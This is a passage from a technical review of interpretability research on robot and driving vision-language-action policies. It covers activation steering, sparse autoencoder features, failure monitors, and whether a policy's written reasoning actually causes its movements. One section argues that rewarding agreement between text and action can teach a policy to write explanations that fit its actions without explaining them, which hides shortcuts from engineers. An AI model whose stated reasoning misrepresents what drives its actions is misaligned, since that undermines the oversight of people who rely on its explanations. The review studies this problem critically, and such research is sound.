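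One observation does suggest that the policy itself stores movements. When the recording ran out and the policy regained control, the arm cycled through fragments of its trained tasks in the places where it had learned them. The interrupted task had left the policy in an unfamiliar situation, and it seems to have fallen back on familiar movements, much like the policy in the cup test. The same policy may therefore adjust its movements in ordinary scenes but replay stored ones in unfamiliar situations.

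### How the movement was chosen

The injection experiments are good evidence that, just before π0.5 carries out a movement, its activations specify a particular path that the robot can follow without referring to the object again. It's unclear whether that path is fixed relative to the robot's workspace or to the whole scene. Grant and colleagues note that shifting the entire simulated world would distinguish the two, but they didn't try it.

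The experiments don't show how the policy arrived at that path. It could have located the toy in the camera image and computed a route to it, or recognised the scene and recalled a route that usually works there. Either process could produce the same activations in the last two layers, and injecting them would then give the same result.

In another experiment, Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler and added a single direction, representing a chosen task, to an early layer of its vision-language model. The policy completed that task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 6 of 150 for a random direction of the same size. Because the edit came early, the later layers could still use the current images and had to produce the movement. But the direction came from runs in the same scene, so a remembered route would also have worked. If the researchers moved the target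 and then made the same edit, a policy that locates objects should reach for the new position, while one that recalls a route should go to the old one.

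## Can internal analysis show which cue a policy uses?

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a robot to put one object, such as an apple, in a basket. At the word for that object, they edited the policy's activations to redirect it to another object, such as a banana. They kept the edit the same but moved the objects and the basket for every trial. In all 60 trials the robot went for the substituted object, and in 56 it put that object in the basket. A robot following a remembered route would have missed most of the time, so the policy must have used its cameras to locate the objects.

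The cue that determines the choice is harder to identify in an unedited policy. The instruction is the easiest cue to study because researchers can reword or delete it without changing the scene.

### Is the instruction present, and does the policy use it?

Grant and colleagues gave policies six kinds of instruction, including the correct one, an empty one, one containing "don't" and one that changed partway through the attempt. The probe accuracy of over 99% mentioned earlier is for distinguishing these kinds, and they list a score only for π0.5. Because the kinds differ in length and in telltale words, a probe could distinguish them without any information about what the instruction asks for. When told not to do a task, π0.5 still completed it in 29 of 30 attempts, so it evidently didn't act on the negation.

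Grant and colleagues also take the probe's accuracy as a sign that π0.5 still perceives the scene properly after training on LIBERO. They conclude that its failures with moved objects arise later, where it generates movements. But the probe only identifies the kind of instruction, so its accuracy can't show whether the network has located the objects.

Editing the activations gives better evidence about whether a policy uses the instruction. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words, then added the average difference that the real instruction makes at each position back into the activations. GR00T N1.5 completed the chosen task in 93 of 100 attempts, X-VLA in 50 of 90 and SmolVLA in 26 of 50. Random edits of the same size led to 10 successes in 100, 3 in 90 and none in 150. OpenVLA-OFT hardly responded, with 8 successes in 30 attempts compared with 6 without the edit.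 Including π0.5, whose result appeared earlier, four of the five VLAs therefore represent the goal in a form that can determine what they do. The experiment doesn't show whether they would follow the instruction if the scene suggested a different task.

### Why results without an instruction disagree

Studies of the same model report different success rates without an instruction. The table gives the figures for π0.5.

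| Study | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 68.2% | 56.6% | 71.6% | 10.2% |
| *VLA-Trace* | 70.5% | 46.0% | 71.5% | 10.5% |
| Grant and colleagues, 500 attempts per suite | 55.0% | 31.6% | 56.6% | 5.8% |
| Grant and colleagues, 50 attempts per suite | 62.0% | 22.0% | not tested | 6.0% |

*VLA-Trace* left the words in but blocked every route by which they could affect the action, which should have much the same result as deleting them.

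Grant and colleagues' figures are the lowest in every column. One likely reason is that, in the larger test, their software started all 50 attempts at a task from the same arrangement of objects, so the 500 attempts in each suite cover only ten arrangements. If a policy given no instruction succeeds from half of a task's usual arrangements, a test that uses only one of them could give nearly 0% or nearly 100%, however often the researchers repeat it.

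This would make the figures erratic, but it wouldn't explain why they are low in all four suites. The smaller test, with five random seeds per task, also gave low figures. Grant and colleagues' version of π0.5 seems to have been weaker even with correct instructions. It succeeded in 86.4% to 92.6% of attempts, depending on the suite, compared with 93.5% to 99.5% in *VLA-Trace*.

The differences between models are even larger. On LIBERO-Object, where the surrounding objects reveal the target, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of attempts without an instruction. SmolVLA succeeded in 89.2% of attempts with an instruction but failed all 500 without one. SmolVLA's result is a clear exception to Grant and colleagues' general conclusion that VLAs use the instruction only when the scene leaves the goal unclear. A model's reliance on the instruction also depends on its training. A version of SmolVLA trained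 on MetaWorld, another set of simulated tasks, succeeded in 82% of attempts at the easy tasks without an instruction and 85% with one.

SmolVLA's failures on LIBERO-Object don't show that it uses the instruction to choose an object. It also failed when the instruction was a single word or irrelevant text, so it may just need input that resembles its training data. Naming another object on the table and watching which one the robot picks up would help to settle this, but Grant and colleagues report no such test for SmolVLA.

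### How the words reach the movement

*VLA-Trace* uses attention knockout, which stops chosen positions in a network from using information from other positions. In π0.5, the image and text positions first exchange information within the vision-language model, and the action expert then uses information from both. Cutting the action expert off from the text positions left success on LIBERO-Goal at 96.5%, but blocking the earlier exchange between images and text reduced it to 11.5%.

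The instruction therefore determines the goal but reaches the action expert mainly through activations at the image positions. Someone who looked only at the last step could wrongly conclude that π0.5 ignores its instruction. *VLA-Trace* concludes that π0.5's dependence on images limits the role of language, which is hard to reconcile with the LIBERO-Goal result.

Knockouts can also make a route look more important than it is. On LIBERO-Long, blocking the exchange between images and text reduced success to zero. Also cutting the action expert off from the text brought success back to 71.5%. The exchange can't be essential for those tasks if the policy does well with even less information. Text that hasn't mixed with the images probably disrupts the movement because it is unfamiliar to the action expert.

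Wulff and Cangelosi changed the wording itself and looked for the layers of the action expert where each change mattered. They used 10,000 moments from LIBERO-Long demonstrations and altered the instructions in five ways:

- They replaced a word with a synonym.
- They replaced a word with a more general one, such as "fruit" for "apple".
- They reversed a direction, such as "left" to "right".
- They named an object that wasn't in the scene.
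- They removed the instruction.

Reversed directions had the largest estimated effects in the early layers, especially layer 1 of π0.5 and layers 3, 5 and 7 of GR00T N1.7. GR00T N1.7 processed most of the language in roughly its first ten layers, although removing the instruction had the largest effect in the late layers. In π0.5, language had the most influence in the earliest layers, around layer 6 and after layer 12. Changing verbs had a slightly larger effect than changing nouns in π0.5, while the opposite was true in GR00T N1.7.

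Naming an absent object affected GR00T N1.7 about as much as using a synonym, so the policy may ignore which object the instruction names. In LIBERO-Long, the scene nearly always identifies the task, so the training data rarely required the policy to use the noun.

Wulff and Cangelosi also ran no rollouts. They compared every predicted movement with the original demonstration, so a policy that correctly went right when told "right" would have been marked wrong if the demonstration went left. Their results show where words influence the movement, but because of this scoring, they can't show whether the policy uses the words correctly.

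It is also unclear why attribution patching tracked the true effects in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that a straight-line estimate gets worse when a change has to pass through many later layers. But depth alone can't be the reason, since GR00T N1.7's action network has 32 layers and π0.5's has 18. They also suggest that reversed directions trigger a sudden change in π0.5 that a straight line can't capture. In four layers, restoring the original activations reduced the error substantially, while attribution patching predicted almost no effect or a slight increase. But leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation only from 0.089 to 0.097, so most of the mismatch remains unexplained.

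### What gets lost in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could suggest which cues a policy uses besides the instruction, if the SAE's features preserve what the policy needs. Grant and colleagues checked whether they do by replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions and running the policy. In one version, the SAE reconstructed the activations at each position in the network separately. In the other, it reconstructed their average over all positions, and the researchers wrote the result back to every position.

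| Success rate | No SAE | Positions handled separately | Positions averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

The averaging SAE for π0.5 explained over 95% of the variance, yet success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. This could happen if, for example, the 50 positions of an action chunk shared 96% of their variance. An average could preserve all of that and lose the remaining 4%, which may be what distinguishes the start of a reach from the closing of the gripper.

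Not all SAEs have this problem, since averaging did little harm in SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5. It also depends on how researchers write the result back. When Grant and colleagues kept the original activations and added only the SAE's edit to them, averaging no longer caused a collapse in OpenVLA-OFT or X-VLA. They didn't report this test for π0.5.

Removing a single feature changed nothing in 92% of cases in OpenVLA-OFT, the highest share among the models tested, and in 28% in SmolVLA, the lowest. In most layers of π0.5's action expert, at least 40% of removals lowered the success rate by 50 points or more. Even a loss that large doesn't identify which cue the policy uses, because the arm may just need the feature to move properly.

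### Features linked to events and failures

Jin and colleagues narrow the search to features that change at important moments in a task. They find these moments from the gripper's path and group similar ones, such as grasps or releases. They then rank each feature by how closely its activity matches a brief pulse or a switch at those moments. In OpenVLA, removing the top five features one at a time lowered the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average, while removing random features made almost no difference. Removing features chosen only for being very active around those moments lowered it to just 63.8%, so the timing of changes in activity helped identify the features that mattered.

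The ranking was less useful in π0.5. Removing a top-ranked feature from its action expert nearly always made the policy fail, whichever ranking the researchers used. Removing one from its vision-language model had little effect. In OpenVLA and π0.5's action expert, removing a feature chosen for one task also hurt performance on other tasks about as much. These features are probably used for movements that many tasks share, so they don't show how a policy recognises a particular task.

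Gentler edits can change how a robot moves without making it fail. Amplifying one feature in π0.5 by half made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher than usual, and amplifying another in a different task made it lift the bowl 7.2 cm higher. The robot succeeded in all 50 of these attempts. One of the two features came from the random sample, so a feature's rank did not reliably predict how useful it was for steering.

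Jin and colleagues also trained π0.5 to move a real arm towards red or yellow chips, with layouts balanced so that the policy couldn't succeed by replaying a path. Suppressing selected features in layer 17 of the action expert left the gripper farther from the chips named in the instruction. The balanced layouts make this a better test of which cue the policy uses than most LIBERO tasks. However, the extra distance could be due to the arm moving badly rather than the policy no longer using the colour. Jin and colleagues leave reliable control over the chosen colour to future work.

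Ahmed and colleagues use named features to detect failures while the robot is working. Their monitor learns how the features behave in successful and failed attempts. For π0.5 in simulation, it caught 99% of failures, typically 10 steps after they began, with false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. A monitor that used all the activations caught 95%, typically after 25 steps, with false alarms in 6%. The two were almost equal on a standard measure of how well a score separates failures from successes, at 0.991 and 0.988, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

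On a real arm, the main monitor scored 0.70 and 0.60 on two tasks, not clearly better than chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the operator stopping each failing attempt after about two seconds, which left little of the failure to detect. One variant did better, catching 8 of 11 failures in the first task with one false alarm.

Explaining a failure proved harder than detecting it. The monitor's written diagnosis gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. Feature names could also mislead, even when the feature clearly affected movement. When a π0.5 feature named for movement in one direction was held at a high value, the share of steps in that direction fell from 36% to 6%.

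The monitor also can't identify a visual shortcut, because its concepts cover states such as "bowl grasped" and decisions such as "gripper closing next", but not the camera's position or the background colour. It might report that the gripper closed too early, but not that an unusual background led the policy to close it.

The rule for accepting feature names may also discard useful evidence. Swann and colleagues had concluded that most SAE features in VLAs are memorised, meaning that they fire in only a few episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues dispute this, attributing the result to the earlier method, which averaged all positions and relied on a person to name the features. They find many general features with their own method, but they keep a name only if it holds across many new episodes. A feature that fires in just one kitchen would fail that test, even though the policy might use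 it to identify the kitchen and select the task associated with it.

### Tracing behaviour to demonstrations

Once researchers have found a feature, they can look for the training data that taught it. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* does this with block-sparse features, which are small groups of directions instead of single ones. The position of a gripper takes three numbers to describe, and an ordinary SAE tends to split such a quantity into many features that each cover one region. A block can hold it as a single feature:

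$$\hat h=\sum_g z_g D_g .$$

Here $\hat h$ is the reconstruction of the activations, $D_g$ holds the three directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ is a list of three numbers. The overall size of $z_g$ gives the strength of the feature, and the relative values of its three numbers can show, for example, where the gripper is.

In the test with the apple and the banana, the policy completed the redirected task in 93.3% of trials after edits to block-sparse features and in 75.0% after edits to ordinary SAE features. But ordinary features did better when the researchers edited the image positions and tested the edits on new scenes. They reproduced 97.3% of the effect of activation patching, compared with 84.6% for blocks.

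One block in π0.5 became active when a robot recovered from a missed grasp. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* traces this block to recordings in the DROID dataset. The researchers retrained the policy so that it did not learn from the actions around those moments, which made up 1.38% of the training tokens. They then closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and measured how long the policy took to reopen it.

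Leaving out the small selection of data and retraining raised the average recovery time from 3.13 to 12.93 seconds, while leaving out a random selection of the same size raised it to only 4.34 seconds. The paper's text gives 1.89 and 14.25 seconds for what seems to be the same comparison, which is also an increase. The retrained policy still completed all 20 ordinary attempts. The small selection therefore contributed a great deal to this particular skill, although the policy could still recover without it, only more slowly.

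Tracing can also start from the robot's failures, without a feature in between. The influence of demonstration $i$ on a policy's success can be written as

$$I_i=J(D)-J(D\setminus i),$$

where $J$ is the success rate after training, $D$ is the full set of demonstrations, and $D\setminus i$ is the set without demonstration $i$. If success in front of a green background is 60% with the demonstration and 63% without it, its influence there is −3 points. Retraining once per demonstration would take too long, so practical methods estimate the influence. A person still has to notice what the most harmful demonstrations have in common.

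In a bookshelf task, researchers traced a policy's failures to particular demonstrations and found that background colour was a misleading cue. Rebalancing the data raised success to 84%. The improvement supports the diagnosis, because colour isn't useful in training once it stops predicting the right action. But rebalancing can also change how much training data the policy gets for each movement, which could also explain the improvement. Changing only the background and comparing the robot's movements would separate the two explanations.

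### What would count as finding a shortcut

The policy described earlier gives equal weight to the cup and to the bowl beside it. To find this shortcut through internal analysis, researchers would first need scenes in which the cup and the bowl move independently, so that they can tell which activations represent the bowl's position. They would then edit those activations as if the bowl had moved 20 cm to the right, without changing the camera image. If the policy gives the bowl half the weight, its reach should shift 10 cm to the right. Edits of the same size to unrelated activations should not cause this shift.

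The researchers would also need to move the real bowl without editing the network. Moving it 20 cm should make the robot miss the cup by the same 10 cm, and blocking the bowl's influence inside the network should then bring the reach back to the cup. If the edit works but moving the real bowl changes nothing, the researchers have found a way to steer the policy, but not a cue it normally uses.

The apple and banana experiment comes close to this standard, but the cue it examines is the target's name, which a policy should use. None of these VLA studies completes all the steps for a cue that a policy should ignore.

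## Does a robot's written reasoning explain its actions?

Some robot policies write a few sentences about the scene and their next step before they move. If the robot goes to the wrong bowl, an engineer can read what it wrote. This is easier than finding a cue in the policy's activations, which takes careful edits and many rollouts. But the text may not explain the robot's actions, because a policy can learn to produce sensible sentences and movements without the movements depending on the sentences.

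*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) trained a VLA to write text before predicting each action. This text, called embodied chain-of-thought, describes the robot's plan, the current sub-task, the intended motion and visible features of the scene. Robot recordings don't come with such text, so other pretrained models generated it afterwards. The training text is therefore a plausible commentary on each movement and may not match the demonstrator's actual reasons.

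*DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) labelled 273,465 moments from LIBERO demonstrations this way. A large vision-language model described the moments when the gripper opened or closed, and a smaller one described the rest. When told to turn on the stove, the trained policy writes that the stove is at the middle right of the table, the arm is nearby and the next step is to turn the knob.

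If $z$ is the text and $o$ is the observation together with the instruction, such a policy has the form

$$\pi(a,z\mid o)=\pi(z\mid o)\,\pi(a\mid z,o).$$

The last term contains both $o$ and $z$, so the action can depend on the text, the camera images, or both. The formula still holds if the policy ignores the text completely.

### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful.

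In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on demonstrations with reasoning text but left the text out of some examples, so that the policy could also act without writing. On LIBERO-90, a larger set of LIBERO tasks, it succeeded about 90% of the time without writing, roughly the same as a policy that wrote out its reasoning at every step. Replacing the text with filler tokens brought no improvement, so extra computation doesn't explain the benefit of training on reasoning. Learning to write about objects and sub-tasks seems to have improved what the network extracts from images. On a real robot, the policy that wrote its reasoning still did best, though it was about three times slower.

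Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern. DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 97.0% of LIBERO rollouts, compared with 93.8% for a version trained the same way but without text. Blanking out the text in the finished policy lowered success only to 96.5%, so most of the benefit came from training on the text rather than from reading it while acting.

They argue that imitation alone produces decorative text and that reinforcement learning makes the text matter, but their results with the text blanked out don't support this. Reinforcement learning made the policy more robust, but apparently not more dependent on its text. When they restricted the arm's joints so that it had to move differently, the policy trained only by imitation lost 32.0 points, about as much as a policy that writes no text, while the version with reinforcement learning lost 24.4. When they also blanked out the text, the imitation-only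 policy lost a further 4.3 points and the reinforcement-trained one lost a further 3.8.

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) says it is still unclear which kinds of reasoning improve control, because earlier studies changed the reasoning text, the network's design and its training at the same time.

### Better driving without better reasoning

Foutter and colleagues looked for a link between reasoning and performance in Alpamayo, a family of driving models from Nvidia. These models write a short explanation and then plan a path for the car. The researchers used 200 driving scenes to compare the model before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator saw the camera image with both explanations and judged whether they differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version planned a path closer to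 the human driver's.

Sideways error fell most reliably when the later version also gave a better explanation. But the path often improved even when the explanation hadn't changed, neither explanation fitted the scene, or the earlier explanation was better. When the two explanations were similar, error along the direction of travel improved about as much whether or not they fitted the scene.

Foutter and colleagues fairly call the link inconclusive. The comparison shows that driving can improve without better explanations, but nobody changed the text, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the text influenced any particular path.

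### Faithfulness as an intervention

Their definition of faithfulness does involve changing it. They divide the text into steps $z_1,\dots,z_K$. In their driving model, $z_1$ describes the scene, $z_2$ justifies a manoeuvre and $z_3$ states the decision, such as keeping to the lane. A policy is faithful if overwriting step $k$ with some other text $z_k'$ gives

$$p\big(a\mid \mathrm{do}(z_k=z_k'),\,o,\,z_{<k}\big)=\mathbb{E}\big[p(a\mid z_K)\big],$$

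where $z_{<k}$ stands for the earlier steps and the average is over whatever the policy writes after $z_k'$. The observation $o$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so it can affect the action only through the text. If someone changes "keep to the lane" to "turn right", the car must turn right, even if the camera images would have led it straight on.

Taken literally, the definition is too strict for any working robot to meet. The words "turn right" don't give the position of the kerb, so a car that planned its path from those words alone would hit it. A reasonable weaker standard requires the text to determine what the robot does, but lets the robot use its cameras to work out the details of how to do it.

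Because interventions are hard to build into training, Foutter and colleagues use consistency instead. They check five pairs: the scene against its description, the description against the justification, the justification against the decision, and both the decision and the justification against the planned path. Each check $R$ scores 1 or 0, and the overall score is their product,

$$F=\prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v),$$

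so a single mismatch brings it to zero.

They prove that a faithful policy always passes, given perfect checks. A policy that writes "turn right" and goes left can't be letting the decision determine the path in the ordinary sense of the words. (The proof assumes this ordinary sense. A policy that reliably went left whenever it wrote "right" would be under the control of its text and still fail.)

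Written reasoning can match an action without causing it, because the two can have a common cause. In the cup experiment described earlier, purple cups always went to the left in training. Suppose a policy that relies on colour is shown a purple cup and told to put it on the left. It writes "the cup should go on the left" and puts it there. The sentence is true and matches the movement, but the cup's colour produced both, so deleting the sentence would not change the movement.

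### Training for consistency

Foutter and colleagues trained a small vision-language model, Pinocchio, to judge the five checks, using labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those labels matched the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. They then trained a driving policy on about 100,000 American scenes, rewarding both path accuracy and favorable ratings from Pinocchio. They compared it with policies trained on other rewards, including one that swapped in different reasoning text to test whether the text mattered. The table gives results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

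| Reward added after imitation | Average path error | Passed all five checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Path accuracy, with swapped text | 4.20 | 43.9% |
| Agreement with reference reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Path accuracy and consistency | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Rewarding consistency raised consistency by 18 points compared with rewarding accuracy alone, but it also increased path error by about 4%. Some of that gain may reflect Gemini's biases, since Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and scored the final test. The policy trained with swapped text came closest to the interventional definition, but the test measured only consistency, so the table doesn't show whether the policy's text became more faithful.

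They also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The consistency-trained policy responded appropriately in both its text and its path 7.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. They call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but the percentages correspond to about five scenes and three, too few to support a claim about robustness.

### Text that matches the movement without explaining it

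In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured agreement and influence separately. They tested ORION, a driving model whose movements usually matched its text. At low speeds, ORION sped up in 96.5% of the cases where its text called for acceleration.

They then took a passage that ORION had written before braking and inserted it while the car drove along an empty road. The passage shortened the planned path in 81.9% of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres over three seconds. This is not good evidence of faithfulness, because controls showed that the effect did not depend on the passage's meaning. The same words in random order had almost exactly the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. Of the texts they wrote by hand, only the instruction to accelerate made ORION brake more than usual.

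Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite combination. Its text and movement agreed less often, partly because the text kept calling for braking after the car had already slowed almost to a stop. But inserting a sentence about a car ahead made it slow down, leaving it 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been after 5.9 seconds. Inserting an instruction to accelerate lengthened its planned path. As a check on the method, Nguyen and colleagues also reinserted each model's own text, which left the planned path unchanged.

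The size of the effect in Alpamayo is probably an overestimate, since the simulator's images differ from the real footage it learned from, which may have made it rely less on its cameras. Because it depends on text, a false statement that the road was clear could override what the cameras showed when an obstacle was less conspicuous, though not when it was prominent.

### Repairing a wrong instruction

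Written reasoning can also determine what a robot arm does. Trinh and colleagues point out that in the original work on embodied chain-of-thought, rewriting the reasoning based on human feedback raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. Those robots had received correct instructions. In their own experiment, Trinh and colleagues gave DeepThinkVLA wrong instructions and tested how much correct reasoning could make up for them.

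They replaced the object names in each LIBERO-Goal instruction, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". When the policy reasoned from the wrong instruction, it succeeded at the original task in 11.5% of 600 rollouts, compared with 97.3% normally. In the repair condition, before every chunk of ten actions, they ran the policy on the current camera image with the correct instruction, saved the text it wrote and discarded its actions. They then ran it again with the wrong instruction and inserted the saved text.

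Success recovered by 47.8 percentage points to 59.3%, and all ten tasks improved, by 10.0 to 86.7 points. A policy that took its goal only from the instruction and the images could not have gained this much from the inserted text. But success was still 38.0 points below normal, and the researchers had predicted a shortfall of only 5 to 15 points. Evidently, either the wrong instruction still had some influence or the conflict between the two texts disrupted the policy.

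The repair also removed misleading text and supplied correct text at the same time. Even the altered instruction contains the words "turn on", which point towards the stove. Trinh and colleagues note that pairing the wrong instruction with no text would separate the two effects.

This test used LIBERO-Goal, a suite in which language alone determines the goal, so the images did not favor any particular task. The experiment therefore shows that text can supply a goal when the scene leaves it open, but not that text can override a scene the policy associates with a different task.

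### Corrected text, unchanged movement

Karnik, Lee and colleagues got a very different result from the same policy in *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026). In one example, DeepThinkVLA wrote that it was holding the cream cheese while still approaching it. When they corrected the statement, the next movement barely changed.

To make such corrections automatically, they trained a second network to estimate, word by word, whether the policy's text was leading to a mistake, and to steer it towards better words. The share of correct statements rose from 69.3% to 90.2% for whether the gripper held an object, and from 68.8% to 85.9% for what to do next. The corrections changed the outcome of some rollouts but didn't improve the overall success rate, which went from 78.9% to 78.3% over 1,509 rollouts on LIBERO-Plus. They turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

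They then substituted various texts in the same 100 rollouts.

| Text supplied to DeepThinkVLA | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Stated action reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

No substitution made a statistically significant difference compared with the policy's own text, although a test this size could miss a real effect of several points. Each substitution changed the gripper's commands in about a fifth to a quarter of the edited chunks. But correct reasoning didn't bring the gripper measurably closer to the target, and reversing the stated action didn't keep it away from the target.

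Karnik and colleagues also report that only 9.0% of statements about grasping or releasing were followed by the stated finger movement within the next chunk, while 14.9% were followed by the opposite movement. These figures probably understate how well the text matches the movement. A robot that writes "grasp the bowl" may need several chunks to reach it, and one that writes "release the bowl in the basket" has to keep its grip until it reaches the basket.

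These results probably differ from those of the repair experiment mostly because of the instruction. In the tests by Karnik and colleagues, the instruction was correct throughout, so the policy didn't need the text to identify its goal. In the repair experiment, only the inserted text named the right object. Many of the corrections in the tests by Karnik and colleagues also concerned the state of the grasp, which the wrist camera shows too.

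It is harder to explain why gibberish did no harm in Karnik and colleagues' tests. When Yin and colleagues gave DeepThinkVLA random text, its average success on LIBERO fell from 96.8% to 85.1%, and its success on LIBERO-Goal fell to 60.2%. Yin's team tested the version trained only by imitation, whereas Karnik's tested the one with reinforcement learning. The random text and the mix of tasks may also have differed.

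Correcting Alpamayo 1.5's text through steering did reduce its collision rate, from 15.3% to 10.7% on 300 difficult driving clips. Karnik and colleagues also cite the car's slowing after statements about braking, but this evidence is weak because the total slowdown they report, 24.0 metres per second over 6,066 statements, averages 0.004 metres per second per statement.

### Checking movements against the plan

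A robot can also use its text to reject bad movements before making them. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds this check to a version of π0 that writes a plan. For a step such as "pick up the soup", the policy generates ten candidate movements. A simulator predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model compares the final image with the plan. The robot carries out the first candidate whose predicted outcome matches the plan.

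The method succeeded 94% to 97% of the time on familiar tasks. It improved on earlier methods by up to 15% when the robot had to combine skills in new ways. It succeeded in only 45% of rollouts with a new viewpoint and background, but still beat the next-best method by more than 17 points. The check can't help if all ten candidates are bad, and the vision-language model sometimes misjudges fine contact between the gripper and an object. The experiments also used LIBERO's own simulator to predict outcomes, while a real robot would need a learned world model or a detailed virtual copy of its surroundings.

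Wu and colleagues' method enforces agreement between a robot's written reasoning and its movements, though they describe it as enforcing faithfulness. Suppose the robot writes that it will reach for the soup, but nine of its ten candidate movements go to the cream cheese out of habit and the tenth happens to reach the soup. The check selects the tenth, so an observer sees the robot do what it wrote, even though the policy still produces its movements in the same way. The nine rejected candidates are more informative for finding shortcuts than the movement the robot made.

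### When the text reveals a shortcut

When a robot does the wrong task, its written reasoning can help locate the shortcut. If the text correctly names the soup but the arm goes to the cream cheese, something other than the text steered the arm. If the text names the wrong object, the error arose earlier. Suppose the robot that carried out the wrong task because of its camera viewpoint had written "pick up the tissue bag" when the instruction asked for the snack bag. The viewpoint would then probably have influenced the choice of target before the policy planned any movement. If an engineer corrected the sentence and the arm went to the snack bag instead, the viewpoint would have affected the robot's actions at least partly through the text.

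Agreement between the written reasoning and the action is much weaker evidence, since the text may leave out the cue that matters. The labelling prompt for DeepThinkVLA called for the locations of objects relevant to the instruction and reasons for the next step. That gives little reason to mention the camera angle or the background colour, so a policy trained on the resulting text is unlikely to write that it went left because the wall was blue. Even a true sentence such as "the cup is on the left" doesn't show whether the policy found the cup by looking at it or by looking at the bowl beside it.

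Training a model to act may make it worse at explaining. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) compared driving models with the general vision-language models they came from and found that training for driving lowered scores on questions about cause and effect by 2 to 34 percentage points. It leaves open whether the models' explanations reflect causal reasoning or just fluent description.

Rewarding a policy when its text agrees with its movement can make a shortcut harder to spot, because the training removes mismatches that would have exposed the shortcut. A policy can earn this reward by using its text to choose the movement, or by learning to write explanations that fit the movement it would have made anyway. Pinocchio would give both policies the same score. To tell them apart, an engineer would have to change the text and see whether the robot moves differently.

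## What does success in new settings prove?

A policy's written reasoning can agree with its movements without causing them, so the best evidence of real learning is what a robot can do in places and at tasks that weren't in its training. A policy that had only memorized where the sink was in each training home would fail in a new home.

In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) sent wheeled robots with arms into homes that were not in the training data. The robots cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in jobs lasting 10 to 15 minutes, which included putting dishes in the sink, wiping up spills and making beds. The policy had learned from about 400 hours of recordings of this kind of robot in other homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and captioned images from the web.

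The policy had never seen these rooms, so it can't have succeeded by remembering where objects were. After training on LIBERO, where objects barely move, the same model often reached for an object's old position, so that habit seems to come from narrow training data rather than the model's design.

Other shortcuts could still work in a new home. In almost any kitchen, a dirty plate on the counter belongs in the sink, so a policy could often choose the right next step without using the instruction. A policy that locates the cup by its position relative to a bowl would succeed in any new kitchen with the same spacing. Success in a new setting is evidence that the policy doesn't rely on the cues that changed, but it could still rely on cues that stayed the same.

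### New tasks and new robots

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) changed more than the room. The model has about 5 billion parameters and trains on a wider mixture of data, including failed attempts. It also receives labels for how fast and how well the robot performed in each recording. Some examples include a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. When the robot is working, a separate image generator can supply these pictures.

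| Test | What was new | What training had included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 cleaning homes | rooms, furniture and objects | similar chores with the same kind of robot | completed jobs of 10–15 minutes |
| π0.7 folding shirts on a UR5e | the combination of robot and task | folding on smaller robots, other tasks on the UR5e | 80% success |
| π0.7 with reversed instructions | which object goes where | the usual version of each task | clearly better than π0.5 and π0.6 |
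| π0.7 on short tasks, such as wiping headphones | the task | related movements with other objects | worked from the instruction alone |
| π0.7 loading an air fryer | the task | similar appliances in videos of people and in outside datasets | worked with step-by-step coaching |

The shirt-folding test is the hardest to explain as replay. The UR5e setup's two arms are longer and much heavier than those of the robots in the folding data. On the smaller robots, people often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e the policy grasped the cloth from directly above, which suits the longer arms better. Copying the recorded folding movements would not have produced that grasp. The policy may have learned it from other tasks on the UR5e and combined it with what it had learned about folding from the smaller robots.

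Ai and colleagues compared the policy with ten of their most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice steering robots but had never folded a shirt with this one. The operators succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and the policy in 80%, but the operators completed more of the steps on average (90.9%, compared with 85.6% for the policy).

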